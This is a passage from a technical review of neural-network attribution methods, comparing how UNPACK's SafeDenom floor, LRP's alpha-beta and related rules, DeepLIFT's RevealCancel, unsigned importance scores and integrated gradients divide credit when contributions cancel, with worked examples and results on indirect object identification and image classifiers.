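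An absolute floor could not match this bound without losing much of the credit in other units. To keep the absolute shares of these contributions within 1.25 at any degree of cancellation, ε would have to be about 15.9. A unit whose contributions had the same total size but all agreed in sign would then lose 44% of its credit, while with SafeDenom it would lose none.

### Why the floor is the normal rule

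At β = 0.8, SafeDenom takes over whenever the signed sum is less than 80% of the absolute sum, which is the same as the amplification factor A exceeding 1.25. This happens as soon as the opposing contributions exceed one ninth of the supporting ones, well before the near-cancellation that Chen and colleagues present it as protecting against.

| Opposing relative to supporting | A | Shares without a floor | Shares with β = 0.8 | Net credit passed on |
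|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | +1.11 and −0.11 | +1.11 and −0.11 | 100% |
| 50% | 3 | +2 and −1 | +0.83 and −0.42 | 42% |
| 90% | 19 | +10 and −9 | +0.66 and −0.59 | 6.6% |
| 99% | 199 | +100 and −99 | +0.63 and −0.62 | 0.6% |

When the floor applies, only 1/(βA) of the incoming net credit is passed on. An amplification factor of 3 is fairly harmless at a single sum, yet the floor removes 58% of the net credit there. In the earlier Gaussian estimate for GPT-2 small, A was about 10/|Z|, so the floor would apply unless a standard normal variable exceeded 8 in absolute value, which practically never happens. Real contributions are less balanced than that, but where signs are well mixed, UNPACK in effect usually divides by 0.8 times the absolute sum instead of following the ordinary share rule.

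The floor introduces errors where the ordinary share rule was already right. In the earlier example with y = 3z, the share rule gives +30 and −29.7, exactly the effects of removing each contribution. SafeDenom gives +0.188 and −0.187, which are too small by a factor of 159. Contributions to other sums, whose terms all have the same sign, keep their full credit and so move up the ranking.

Some of the divisions in UNPACK are of this harmless kind. In the simpler version, a head starts with credit equal to its direct contribution to the logit. The method then divides this credit among source positions, whose contributions add up to the same number if biases are ignored. Without a floor, the share rule would give each position its own contribution as credit, so adding a floor here can only lose credit. The floor is needed later, mostly at the attention scores. Applying it only to the query and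 key branches might keep most of the stability while losing less credit, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### The indirect object task

They tested UNPACK on indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Alice", the indirect object. The prompt contains "Alice" once and "Bob" twice, so simply copying a name from it would not favor "Alice".

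Researchers like this task because they know a good deal about how GPT-2 small solves it. Chen and colleagues recount that Wang and colleagues (2023) identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. At the second Bob, some heads detect that the name is a repeat. At the end of the prompt, the S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer attention away from Bob, and the name movers then copy Alice to the output. An attribution method should therefore give Alice high credit for the "Alice" logit and treat the two Bobs differently.

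Chen and colleagues ran their ten-prompt test, described earlier, with several values of β. Scores are percentages of all positive credit.

| β | Alice above first Bob | Alice above second Bob | Alice's mean score | First Bob's score for "Bob" | Second Bob's score for "Bob" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | −0.6% | −34.0% | +3.3% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 100% | +21.9% | +8.8% | +3.6% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | +22.1% | +10.3% | +3.9% |
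| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | +32.1% | +15.1% | +5.1% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | +34.3% | +14.7% | +5.1% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% | +42.2% | +15.7% | +5.4% |

Without a floor, the scores are close to useless. Alice receives slightly negative credit on average for her own name. The smallest floor in the table fixes most of this, although the absolute shares can still add up to 10. At β = 0.2, the rankings are already perfect.

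Though it covers only ten prompts, the sweep is good evidence that UNPACK needs a floor, but it gives little reason to prefer β = 0.8 to β = 0.2. At β = 0.2, the floor acts only when the opposing contributions exceed two thirds of the supporting ones, so many more sums would keep all their credit than at 0.8. Chen and colleagues note that the gap between the two Bobs settles at about 10 points from β = 0.6 upward, but that stability doesn't show that the gap is correct.

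### Results on 100 prompts

The main experiments kept β at 0.8 and compared six versions of UNPACK on 100 prompts with GPT-2 small. The three versions that followed keys, queries and values ranked Alice above the first Bob on 99% of prompts and above the second Bob on all of them. The three that followed only keys did so on 55% to 78% and 57% to 73% of prompts, respectively. All six had the same floor, so a floor does not make up for ignoring most of the paths.

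In the preferred version, Alice was the highest-scoring token on 97% of prompts. In the other two versions that followed all three paths, it was highest on only 64% and 51%, because the start-of-text token received a lot of credit. Attention heads often attend to that token when they have nothing to copy. Leaving it out raised the figures to 99% and 98%. The preferred version avoids the problem by weighting each position by how far its value points in the direction of the attention layer's output. On ten prompts, the average similarity to the output at the name-mover heads was 0.93 for Alice's value and 0.08 for the start-of-text token's.

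One of the other versions divides credit at MLPs in proportion to the lengths of the components' contributions. Lengths are never negative, so nothing can cancel at those divisions. This version ranked the names almost exactly as well as the versions with signed, floored divisions, so the signs inside the MLPs seem to add little to the ranking on this task.

Ranking Alice first is also a fairly easy test, because credit for the logit of "Alice" naturally goes to the place the model copied the name from. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the two mentions of Bob. For the logit of "Bob" relative to "Alice", the first mention received +22.2%, close to the +23.9% for simple copying in the control prompts and well above the second mention's +7.3%. Only the second mention looks suppressed, as expected from the known circuit.

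They repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of models trained at several sizes on the same data.

| Model | Control name for its own logit | First Bob for "Bob" | Second Bob for "Bob" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | +30.9% | +26.2% | +1.5% |
| Pythia 410M | +19.9% | +48.8% | −18.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | +15.5% | +41.3% | −39.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | +32.5% | +35.1% | +3.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | +14.7% | +33.9% | −29.3% |

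The second Bob scores below the first in every model. The gap ranges from 25 to 81 points with no clear trend, and the second Bob's score is clearly negative in three models and slightly positive in two. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 2.8-billion-parameter model has a less structured circuit, but they did not test this with interventions, and a method that reverses signs at zero could also produce such differences.

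Another experiment started the recursion from heads with known roles in GPT-2 small and ranked earlier heads by the credit they received. The connections that Wang and colleagues had described came out near the top: the first head of the expected kind had a median rank between 1 and 3, and it appeared in at least 95% of the runs. These ranks count only the branch (query, key or value) that Wang and colleagues had named for each connection. With all branches together, the median ranks were 2 to 4. The rankings leave out MLPs and the first layer's heads. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MLPs and early heads collect large absolute scores simply because so many paths run through them. Limiting each division cannot solve that problem.

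They also removed components' outputs from the inputs of later layers in Pythia and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Within each source layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and the damage averaged 0.86 to 0.96 for effects on MLPs and 0.72 to 0.86 for effects on attention. This result supports UNPACK's measure of how strongly one component drives others, but it does not test SafeDenom, because the scores were standard deviations and vector lengths, which involve no signed denominators.

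The ten-prompt sweep is therefore the only experiment that isolates the floor's effect. It compares the scores with the expected ranking of names and does not remove any part of the model.

### What percentages hide

The sweep also shows a problem with how UNPACK reports its results. Raising β can only reduce the absolute credit along each path, yet Alice's score rises steadily with β, from −0.6% to +42.2%. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger floor dampens credit where contributions cancel, which concentrates the remaining credit at unambiguous positions.

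When β is at least 1, the floor sets every denominator, even if all contributions have the same sign, and the proportions within each division no longer change as β increases. Raising β from 1 to 2 halves the credit at every division, so a path with 4 divisions loses a factor of 16 and a path with 12 loses a factor of 4,096. Long paths therefore lose nearly all their credit. Alice's score rises from 34.3% to 42.2% over this range although the model is unchanged, so her credit must arrive by shorter paths than much of the rest.

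This loss doesn't show up at all when credits are reported as percentages of the total positive credit. Suppose the method is used to attribute a logit difference of 4, and three tokens receive credits of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The credits add up to 0.3, so 92.5% of the difference is missing. The reported scores would be +75%, +25% and −25%. Credits of +4, +1.33 and −1.33, which account for the whole difference, would produce the same percentages.

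For the same reason, comparing percentages between prompts or models is risky. The second Bob's +7.3% and the control name's +23.9% are fractions of different totals, and the floor may have removed more credit from one than from the other. It would help to report the sum of the raw token credits, divided by the logit difference, next to the percentages. Chen and colleagues say that UNPACK conserves credit up to the effect of the floor, but at β = 0.8 the floor could easily remove most of the credit.

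### The missing gate branch

All these results come from one task with short, templated prompts, and from models whose MLPs have no separate gate branch. The UNPACK code supports only GPT-2, the Pythia family, and Pythia's relatives. In those models, a neuron's activation depends on a single sum.

A SwiGLU neuron has two denominators, so UNPACK would first need a rule for splitting credit between them, and SafeDenom would then act on each. If both had an amplification factor of 15, the median in the Gaussian estimate, the floor would pass on only about 8% of the neuron's net credit. With a fixed split, both parts of the credit would be stable even without a floor, as long as the credit arriving at the neuron was proportional to its activation. A floor this high might therefore discard most of the credit in a gated MLP unnecessarily.

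## Treating positive and negative contributions separately

A floor limits the shares by discarding credit. Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule that limits them without discarding any. It divides the positive contributions by their own total and the negative contributions by theirs. Nothing cancels within either total, so neither becomes small just because the two sides are nearly equal.

### The alpha-beta, positive-only and gamma rules

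Let P be the total of the positive contributions to a unit, and N the total size of the negative ones. The alpha-beta rule gives

Rᵢ = α · (rᵢ / P) · R if rᵢ > 0

Rᵢ = −β · (|rᵢ| / N) · R if rᵢ < 0

where α − β = 1. Bach and colleagues wrote the formula with the opposite sign for β, so papers that follow them give the common setting as α = 2 and β = −1 instead of α = 2 and β = 1.

For contributions of +10 and −9.9 and a credit of 1, this setting gives +2 and −1. In general, the positive shares sum to α and the negative shares to −β, so their absolute values sum to at most α + β (3 here), no matter how closely the contributions cancel.

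With α = 1 and β = 0, the opposing contributions get no credit. This positive-only rule, also called the z⁺ rule, gives +1 and 0 in the example. Its shares are never negative and add up to 1, so it cannot amplify credit at any depth. Anders and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to Excitation Backprop, a method for finding the image regions behind a classification.

The gamma rule keeps the single signed sum but first multiplies every positive contribution by 1 + γ. With γ = 0.25, the +10 becomes 12.5, the sum becomes 2.6, and the credits are +4.81 and −3.81. The next table applies the rules to four pairs of contributions, dividing a credit of 1 between each pair.

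| Rule | +10 and −9.9 | +9.85 and −9.9 | +8 and −10 | +10 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rule | +100 and −99 | −197 and +198 | −4 and +5 | +1.11 and −0.11 |
| Alpha-beta (2 and 1) | +2 and −1 | +2 and −1 | +2 and −1 | +2 and −1 |
| Positive-only | +1 and 0 | +1 and 0 | +1 and 0 | +1 and 0 |
| Gamma (0.25) | +4.81 and −3.81 | +5.10 and −4.10 | undefined | +1.09 and −0.09 |

The gamma rule only moves the point at which the denominator reaches zero. With γ = 0.25, it reaches zero when the negative contributions are 25% larger in total than the positive ones.

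In a ReLU network this is usually enough because, leaving biases aside, units with N greater than P receive no credit. For the remaining units, the absolute shares add up to

((1 + γ)P + N) / ((1 + γ)P − N)

This amplification is largest as N approaches P, where it equals (2 + γ)/γ, or 9 for γ = 0.25. In a transformer, many sums are not clipped at zero, so a method also has to divide credit where N is larger than P, and there the gamma rule's amplification has no upper limit. A larger γ raises the value of N, relative to P, at which the amplification becomes infinite. As γ goes to infinity, the gamma rule approaches the positive-only rule.

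The alpha-beta rule is stable because it doesn't account for the relative sizes of the positive and negative totals. In the table, an opposing contribution of −1 in the last column receives as much negative credit as one of −9.9 in the first. A contribution of −0.001 would receive the same amount if it were the only negative one. If there were no negative contributions, the negative term would be 0/0, and a program that skipped it would assign 2 units of credit for every unit received.

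The rule can therefore add amplification where there was little. For contributions of +10 and −1, the amplification factor is only 1.22, but the absolute credits add up to 3, and this increase can compound over layers.

Like SafeDenom, these rules change scores that were already right. In the earlier example with y = 3z, the share rule correctly gave +30 and −29.7, but the alpha-beta rule gives +0.6 and −0.3, and the positive-only rule gives +0.3 and 0.

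### Negative activations and negative sums

Anders and colleagues write the positive-only and gamma rules in terms of positive weights rather than positive contributions. The weight-based and contribution-based forms are equivalent when no activation is negative, as after a ReLU. The positive-only rule was derived for non-negative inputs.

SwiGLU neurons break the assumption because the up projection can make their activations negative. Suppose two neurons have activations of +2.6 and −2.5 and both have an output weight of +1. The "positive" terms are then +2.6 and −2.5. They nearly cancel, which the rule was meant to prevent, and dividing by their sum of 0.1 gives the neurons shares of +26 and −25. A third neuron with an activation of −2 and a weight of −1 would raise the output by 2 but get no credit.

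Sorting the inputs by the sign of the whole contribution (activation times weight) solves this problem. Anders and colleagues' formula for the alpha-beta rule already sorts them this way.

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that the alpha-beta rule can also reverse the sign of every score when the contributions have a negative sum, and that this can easily happen at the logit. For example, suppose contributions of +9.85 and −9.9 sum to a logit of −0.05. The starting credit is −0.05, so the input that raised the logit receives 2 · (−0.05) = −0.1 and the input that lowered it receives +0.05.

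One participant in the discussion of ResNet50 heatmaps changed the gamma rule to favour whichever sign the sum has. This change handles both problems if the program sorts by contribution. For +9.85 and −9.9, the changed rule enlarges the negative side and gives shares of −3.90 and +4.90. Multiplying these by the credit of −0.05 gives +0.20 and −0.25, which have the correct signs.

The rule always enlarges the larger side, so the limit of (2 + γ)/γ now holds for every sum, not only positive ones. The shares still change sign when the sum crosses zero. This is harmless only if the arriving credit also changes sign there, as it does at a logit.

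### DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule

Treating the signs separately can also reveal effects that a single signed sum hides. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which compares a network's run on an input with its run on a reference input, such as a blank image. It splits the difference between the two outputs among the differences in the inputs. At a linear layer, it uses the contributions directly, without dividing them by their sum.

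At an activation function f, the RevealCancel rule measures the effect of the positive contributions twice, once without the negative ones and once with them, and takes the average. It does the same for the negative contributions. If the reference value is x₀, and the positive and negative changes add up to p and −n, then

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x₀ + p) − f(x₀)] + ½ [f(x₀ + p − n) − f(x₀ − n)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x₀ − n) − f(x₀)] + ½ [f(x₀ + p − n) − f(x₀ + p)]

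The two parts, Δy⁺ and Δy⁻, add up to the whole change in f. They are also the Shapley values, a concept from game theory, of the positive and negative groups. Each part is the change in f from adding its group, averaged over the two orders in which the groups can be added. Each positive input's share of Δy⁺ is then proportional to its size, and Δy⁻ is divided among the negative inputs in the same way.

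Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

h = ReLU(i₁ − i₂), o = i₁ − h

With i₁ = 5 and i₂ = 3, h is 2 and o is 3. A proportional rule splits h's value of 2 into +5 for i₁ and −3 for i₂. Since o = i₁ − h, i₁ ends up with 5 − 5 = 0 and i₂ with 3. The larger input gets no credit, even though setting either input to zero would make the output zero.

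RevealCancel gives Δy⁺ = ½ · 5 + ½ · 2 = 3.5 and Δy⁻ = ½ · 0 + ½ · (−3) = −1.5. The score of i₁ is now 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and the score of i₂ is also 1.5. The equal scores reflect that the output depends on both numbers.

The rule is safe from near-cancellation because it divides only by p and n. The ratio Δy⁺/p also cannot exceed the steepest slope of f, which is 1 for a ReLU. For a ReLU with contributions of +10 and −9.9 and a reference of zero, the output is 0.1 and the credits are +5.05 and −4.95. If the +10 drops to 9.85, the output falls to zero and the credits are +4.93 and −4.93. With gradient times input, the credits would instead jump from +10 and −9.9 to zero.

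RevealCancel also works on the bare sigmoid, giving credits of +0.51 and −0.49 for the same contributions that received +52.5 and −52.0 under the identity rule. Much of the improvement comes from the reference. DeepLIFT explains only the difference from the sigmoid's value of 0.5 at zero, and that difference shrinks as the sum of the contributions approaches zero. Even Rescale, the proportional version of DeepLIFT, gives moderate credits of +2.50 and −2.47.

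The drawback is that RevealCancel gives credit to inputs of a neuron that never fired, as with 9.85 and −9.9. Shrikumar and colleagues acknowledge that Rescale is preferable if such inputs are only noise.

In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, the researchers erased up to 157 pixels, chosen by score, to make a small network mistake one digit for another. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel changed the network's output more than erasing those chosen with the other backward methods tested. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in some layers made the results worse.

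They also trained a network to recognise when a simulated DNA sequence contained two particular patterns. Gradient times input and Rescale sometimes gave one of the two patterns a score of zero or below. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this, but also using it in the convolutional layers added noise. These were small networks without gates. RevealCancel applies to a function of one sum, so a SwiGLU neuron would still need a separate rule for multiplying its two branches.

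### Mixed rules on image classifiers

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. By 2019, many were using different rules for different layers, an approach Kohlbrenner and colleagues set out to test. This approach applies the share rule, sometimes with a small ε, to the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers below. Near the input, some users add a "flat" rule that divides a unit's credit equally among all its inputs.

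Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured what fraction of the positive credit fell inside a box drawn around the object the classifier was supposed to recognise. They multiplied this fraction by the ratio of the image's area to the box's area, so spreading credit evenly over the image scores 1.

| Rule | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, with α = 2 and the flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |
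| Mixed, with α = 1 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Share rule in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Positive-only rule in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Equal credit for every pixel | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mixed rules did best on both datasets. Among the uniform rules, the share rule did worse on ImageNet and the alpha-beta rules did worse on Pascal VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the share rule's poor result to noisy gradients, which are worse in the deeper network they used for ImageNet. They attribute the alpha-beta rules' low scores to images that show several kinds of object, because these rules tend to highlight all the objects, whichever class is being explained.

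The evidence is of limited use for language models. The score excludes negative credit, so it can't show whether a rule correctly identifies evidence against an answer. It also rests on the assumption that the classifier relied on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this assumption by covering either the object or the background. Covering the object lowered the classifier's score for the correct class more than covering the background did, which supports the assumption on average but doesn't show which parts of an object mattered.

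### Why positive-only maps lose the class

Two months later, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) gave a mathematical reason why the positive-only rule highlights the same things for every class. At each layer, the rule multiplies the vector of credits by a matrix whose column j holds the shares that unit j gives to its inputs. The matrix has no negative entries.

A product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. This happens because each column of the product is a mixture of the previous product's columns with nonnegative weights. The new columns therefore lie within the cone spanned by the old ones, and the cone keeps narrowing. The theorem requires the layers' matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal (any two units send credit to at least one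 input in common).

A made-up network with two units per layer shows how quickly this can happen. At every layer, the first unit passes 70% of its credit to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. An explanation for "cat" starts with all the credit at the first unit, and one for "dog" starts with all of it at the second.

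| Layers passed | Credit at the first unit, "cat" | Credit at the first unit, "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

The difference between the explanations shrinks by 70% at every layer. After five layers, the heatmaps would look identical.

Negative shares can keep the two explanations apart. If the first unit passed on +2 and −1 and the second −0.5 and +1.5, credit would still be conserved, but the difference between the explanations would grow by a factor of 2.5 at every layer. In this network, the same negative shares also make amplification possible, so a rule that removes them to gain stability loses information about the answer.

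Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. They compared each image's heatmap for the correct class with its heatmap for a random class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical heatmaps. The methods they expected to fail scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example on VGG-16, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were indistinguishable by eye.

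Next, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer. This destroys the classifier, so a faithful heatmap should change. The maps from the same group of methods barely changed, even after some convolutional layers were randomised.

The most direct test started the backward pass from two random vectors instead of the network's output and measured the angle between the results at each layer. For every rule except the share rule and DeepLIFT, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). In the six-layer network, the median similarity for the positive-only rule was within a millionth of 1.

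The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although its matrices contain negative entries and the theorem does not cover it. Larger values of α and β weakened the convergence but made the heatmaps noisy. Keeping some negative credit is therefore not enough to make a rule depend on the class.

DeepLIFT did not converge because, in linear layers, negative credit becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight, so the two signs keep influencing each other. When Sixt and colleagues changed the method to propagate positive and negative credit separately, it converged too.

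### The replies and what they leave open

Kohlbrenner and colleagues, including three of LRP's original authors, had already acknowledged part of the problem. They stated that the alpha-beta rule distinguishes poorly between classes when applied throughout a network. To address this, they used the mixture of rules, and their examples show different heatmaps for a cat and a dog in the same picture.

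Sixt and colleagues replied that the mixture only moves the problem. In VGG-16, the share rule in the three fully connected layers lets the class affect how much credit reaches each region of the image. The maps converge again once the credit enters the convolutional layers, so changing the class or randomising the upper layers can brighten or darken a region but cannot change which details stand out within it. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the mixture did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

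Both sides can be right about VGG-16. If an image shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, changing the brightness of whole regions of the heatmap is enough to move credit from one animal to the other. The score that Kohlbrenner and colleagues used rewards this shift, but the shift is not enough to show which features of the cat the classifier relied on.

Sixt and colleagues also rejected the simpler repair of subtracting a heatmap for all the other classes from the one for the chosen class. In the two-unit example, that would mean subtracting 57.0% from 57.2%. The result depends on the class, but it is a tiny difference between almost identical maps.

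The disagreement remains unsettled. Anders and colleagues, who again include three of LRP's original authors, still recommended mixed rules in 2026, including the alpha-beta rule for lower convolutional layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists failed sanity checks as a common fault of modified backward rules, citing guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, as an example.

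*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such heatmaps as representing the input information that the network used, rather than as scores of the inputs. On that view, a map that stays the same for every class may still be informative, but it can't show whether a part of the input supported a particular answer.

Nobody in this exchange tested a language model. The residual stream should slow convergence, because part of the credit bypasses each layer. If half the credit bypassed each layer in the two-unit example, the difference between "cat" and "dog" would shrink by 35% per layer instead of 70%. After 32 layers, it would still shrink to about a millionth of its original size. ResNet-50 has similar bypasses, and the positive-only rule converged there too.

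### Unsigned scores in language models

Some methods for language models avoid amplification by dropping the signs. The simplest way is to divide credit in proportion to |rᵢ|, which Bach and colleagues used as their example of a rule that conserves credit but misleads. For contributions of +10 and −9.9, the shares are 50.3% and 49.7%. The shares barely change when the sum crosses zero and never exceed 100%.

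Suppose one component promotes an answer by adding 6 to its logit and another suppresses it by subtracting 4, so the logit is 2.

| Rule | Credit to the promoting component | Credit to the suppressing component |
|---|---|---|
| Share rule | +6 | −4 |
| Alpha-beta (2 and 1) | +4 | −2 |
| Positive-only | +2 | 0 |
| Absolute shares | +1.2 | +0.8 |

If later layers don't react, removing the promoting component lowers the logit by 6 and removing the suppressing one raises it by 4. The share rule gives these amounts. The positive-only rule omits the suppressing component, and absolute shares make it look like a weaker promoting component.

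The error carries over to earlier layers. Suppose a single token in the prompt caused the second component to suppress the answer. With absolute shares, the token receives +0.8 and appears to support the answer, although the logit would be 6 instead of 2 without it. The second mention of a repeated name in the indirect object task is such a token.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use a more elaborate unsigned score. They treat the residual stream after each attention layer or MLP as a sum of vectors, y = z₁ + … + zₘ, and score each vector by how close it is to the sum:

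proximity(zⱼ) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Dividing each proximity by the sum of the proximities gives importances between 0 and 1. The method starts at the final residual stream, keeps the connections whose importance exceeds a threshold, and repeats this step at each earlier point it reaches.

These importances are bounded, but they measure how much of the stream a component supplied, not its effect on a particular logit. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and the first determines the logit. Component A writes (4, 0) and component B writes (−1, 5), so the sum is (3, 5). The proximities are 2 for A and 4 for B. B therefore gets 67% of the importance and A gets 33%, although A raised the logit by 4 and B lowered it by 1.

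The score also gives zero importance to large vectors that cancel each other out. In one dimension, for example, contributions of +10, −9.9 and +0.05 add up to 0.15. The first two are so far from the sum that they score zero, so the third gets all the importance. Vectors that point in exactly opposite directions should be less common in a stream with hundreds of dimensions.

Ferrando and Voita tested their method on the indirect object task with GPT-2 small. The routes consisted largely of the attention heads that earlier researchers had found by activation patching, plus several heads that were active on almost every prompt. Comparing the results with those for prompts that contained three different names removed these general-purpose heads. The method took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes.

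The result is good evidence that the method can locate the heads involved in a task, but it is no evidence about the direction of their effects, because the known set includes both heads that copy the right name and heads that suppress the wrong one. Chen and colleagues make this criticism and add that the method follows only the value path through attention. The routes also start from the whole residual stream rather than a logit, so they are the same for every candidate next token.

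Researchers at Anthropic use absolute shares to rank the nodes of attribution graphs. The graphs are built from sparse features supplied by an additional trained network, an approach Chen and colleagues credit to Ameisen and colleagues (2025). To compute the shares, the researchers divide the absolute value of each connection's weight by the sum of the absolute weights of all connections into the same node. The product of these shares along a path can never exceed 1, so near-cancellation at one node cannot inflate the ranking of a few paths. Absolute shares are suited to choosing which nodes to keep, since a strong suppressing feature belongs in the graph as much as a promoting one. Researchers still need the signed weights to decide whether a feature helped or hurt the answer.

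## Averaging over inputs and paths

Floors and separate treatment of positive and negative contributions change how a single backward pass divides credit. Averaging keeps the same rule but runs the backward pass at several inputs and averages the scores. The inputs can be points on a line between the real input and a reference, or noisy copies of the real input. An average over 50 inputs needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while a local rule needs one of each. The two approaches can be combined, since any rule can supply the scores to average.

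### Integrated gradients

Gradient times input gives a part of the model no credit if the slope happens to be zero at the real input, even if changing that part a lot would change the output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe how integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this. The user chooses a baseline input x′, such as a black image. The score of input i is then

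IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dt, with the slope taken at x′ + t(x − x′)

F is the model's output, and t runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the real input x. The method averages the slope along the straight line between them and multiplies this average by the total change in the input. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) because integrating the slopes along the line recovers the whole change in F.

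For a product of two linear branches, averaging along the path gives the same half split as the local rule described earlier. Let the output be g · u, where both branches are linear in x and have no biases, and let the baseline be zero. At a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input, the branches equal t·g and t·u. The slope with respect to the first branch is t·u, and multiplying it by the branch's total change g gives t·g·u. The average of t between 0 and 1 is ½, so each branch receives g·u/2.

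The split is no longer equal if one branch passes through a nonlinear function f. With a gate input a and an up value v, the up path receives v times the average of f(t·a) over the line, and the gate path receives the rest of f(a) · v. These are the results for v = 3:

| Gate function | Gate input | Activation | Gate path | Up path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 2 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
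| SiLU | 2 | 5.28 | 2.94 | 2.34 |
| SiLU | 10 | 30.00 | 15.25 | 14.75 |
| SiLU | −3 | −0.43 | +0.20 | −0.63 |
| Sigmoid | 2 | 2.64 | 0.49 | 2.15 |
| Sigmoid | 10 | 3.00 | 0.21 | 2.79 |

An open SiLU gate is nearly linear, so the gate and up paths each get close to half the credit. A sigmoid gate is already half open at the baseline, and with a = 10 it opens almost fully while the up value is still small, so the up path gets 93% of the credit. For the closed SiLU gate, the two paths get credit of opposite signs.

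Integrated gradients also remains stable where the identity rule failed. With a sigmoid gate, an up value of 3, and contributions of +10 and −9.9 to the gate input, the half split followed by the identity rule gave scores of +78.7 and −78.0. Integrated gradients gives +3.75 and −3.71. Changing the −9.9 to −9.99 hardly affects these scores, because the method never divides by the sum of the contributions.

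Removing either contribution has an effect of between 1.4 and 1.6, and the scores are still about two and a half times as large. Both contributions grow together along the line, so the gate input only moves from 0 to 0.1 and never reaches the flat parts of the sigmoid that limit the effect of a removal.

### Integrated gradients in circuit discovery

Researchers who look for circuits, the small subnetworks responsible for a behaviour, want to know which connections between components matter. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections, or edges, and activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. It uses pairs of prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", which call for different verbs. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

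(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ is u's output on the original prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the altered one, and ∇ᵥL is the slope of the loss with respect to v's input on the original prompt.

This is gradient times input with a baseline, so it has the same weakness where the slope is zero. For example, a loss that measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones is at its minimum on the original prompt. Its slope there is zero, so every edge scores zero.

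Hanna and colleagues therefore replaced the single slope with an average and called the method EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, run the model on each blend, and average the slopes at v's input. The differences z′ᵤ − zᵤ stay the same.

The earlier saturated softmax example shows why averaging slopes along a path helps and how the number of steps affects the result. One component raised an attention score from 0 to 10, which changed the head's output by 1.33. Multiplying the slope at the real input by the change in score gives only 0.002. Integrating the slope exactly from 0 to 10 gives 1.33, while approximating the integral gives 0.83 with five steps and 1.29 with fifty.

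Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough for EAP-IG, though they note that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 to approximate the integral within 5%. In tests on three tasks with GPT-2 small, all settings above two steps produced about equally faithful circuits. They suggest that finding a circuit may not require an accurate integral, and that two similar prompts are probably closer together than an image and a black baseline.

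| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of every edge in GPT-2 small | about 32,500 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| Average of the slopes on the two prompts | 2 | 2 |
| EAP-IG with 5 steps | 6 | 5 |

Hanna and colleagues included the third method in the table as a simple comparison, but it did surprisingly well. EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks, so much of EAP-IG's gain over EAP may come simply from using a second point. The result makes sense for a product of two linear branches, because the slope changes linearly along the line and averaging its values at the two ends gives the exact integral. In the softmax example, however, the same average gives 2.22 instead of 1.33.

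EAP-IG scores also aren't guaranteed to add up to the change in output. As the embeddings move in a straight line, u's output generally follows a curve, but the method multiplies the average slope by the difference between the curve's endpoints. A variant by Marks and colleagues interpolates between activations rather than embeddings. It needs separate runs for each stage of the model, so the compute it requires grows with depth. In a comparison by Hanna and colleagues, it performed about as well as EAP-IG.

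*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a study of how to edit facts stored in language models, uses EAP-IG rather than plain EAP to find the edges to edit, citing saturation as the reason.

### SmoothGrad and SmoothLRP

SmoothGrad averages gradients over a neighbourhood of the input instead of along a line. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, computes the gradient for each copy, and averages the results. Features of the gradient that depend on exactly which neurons are on tend to average out.

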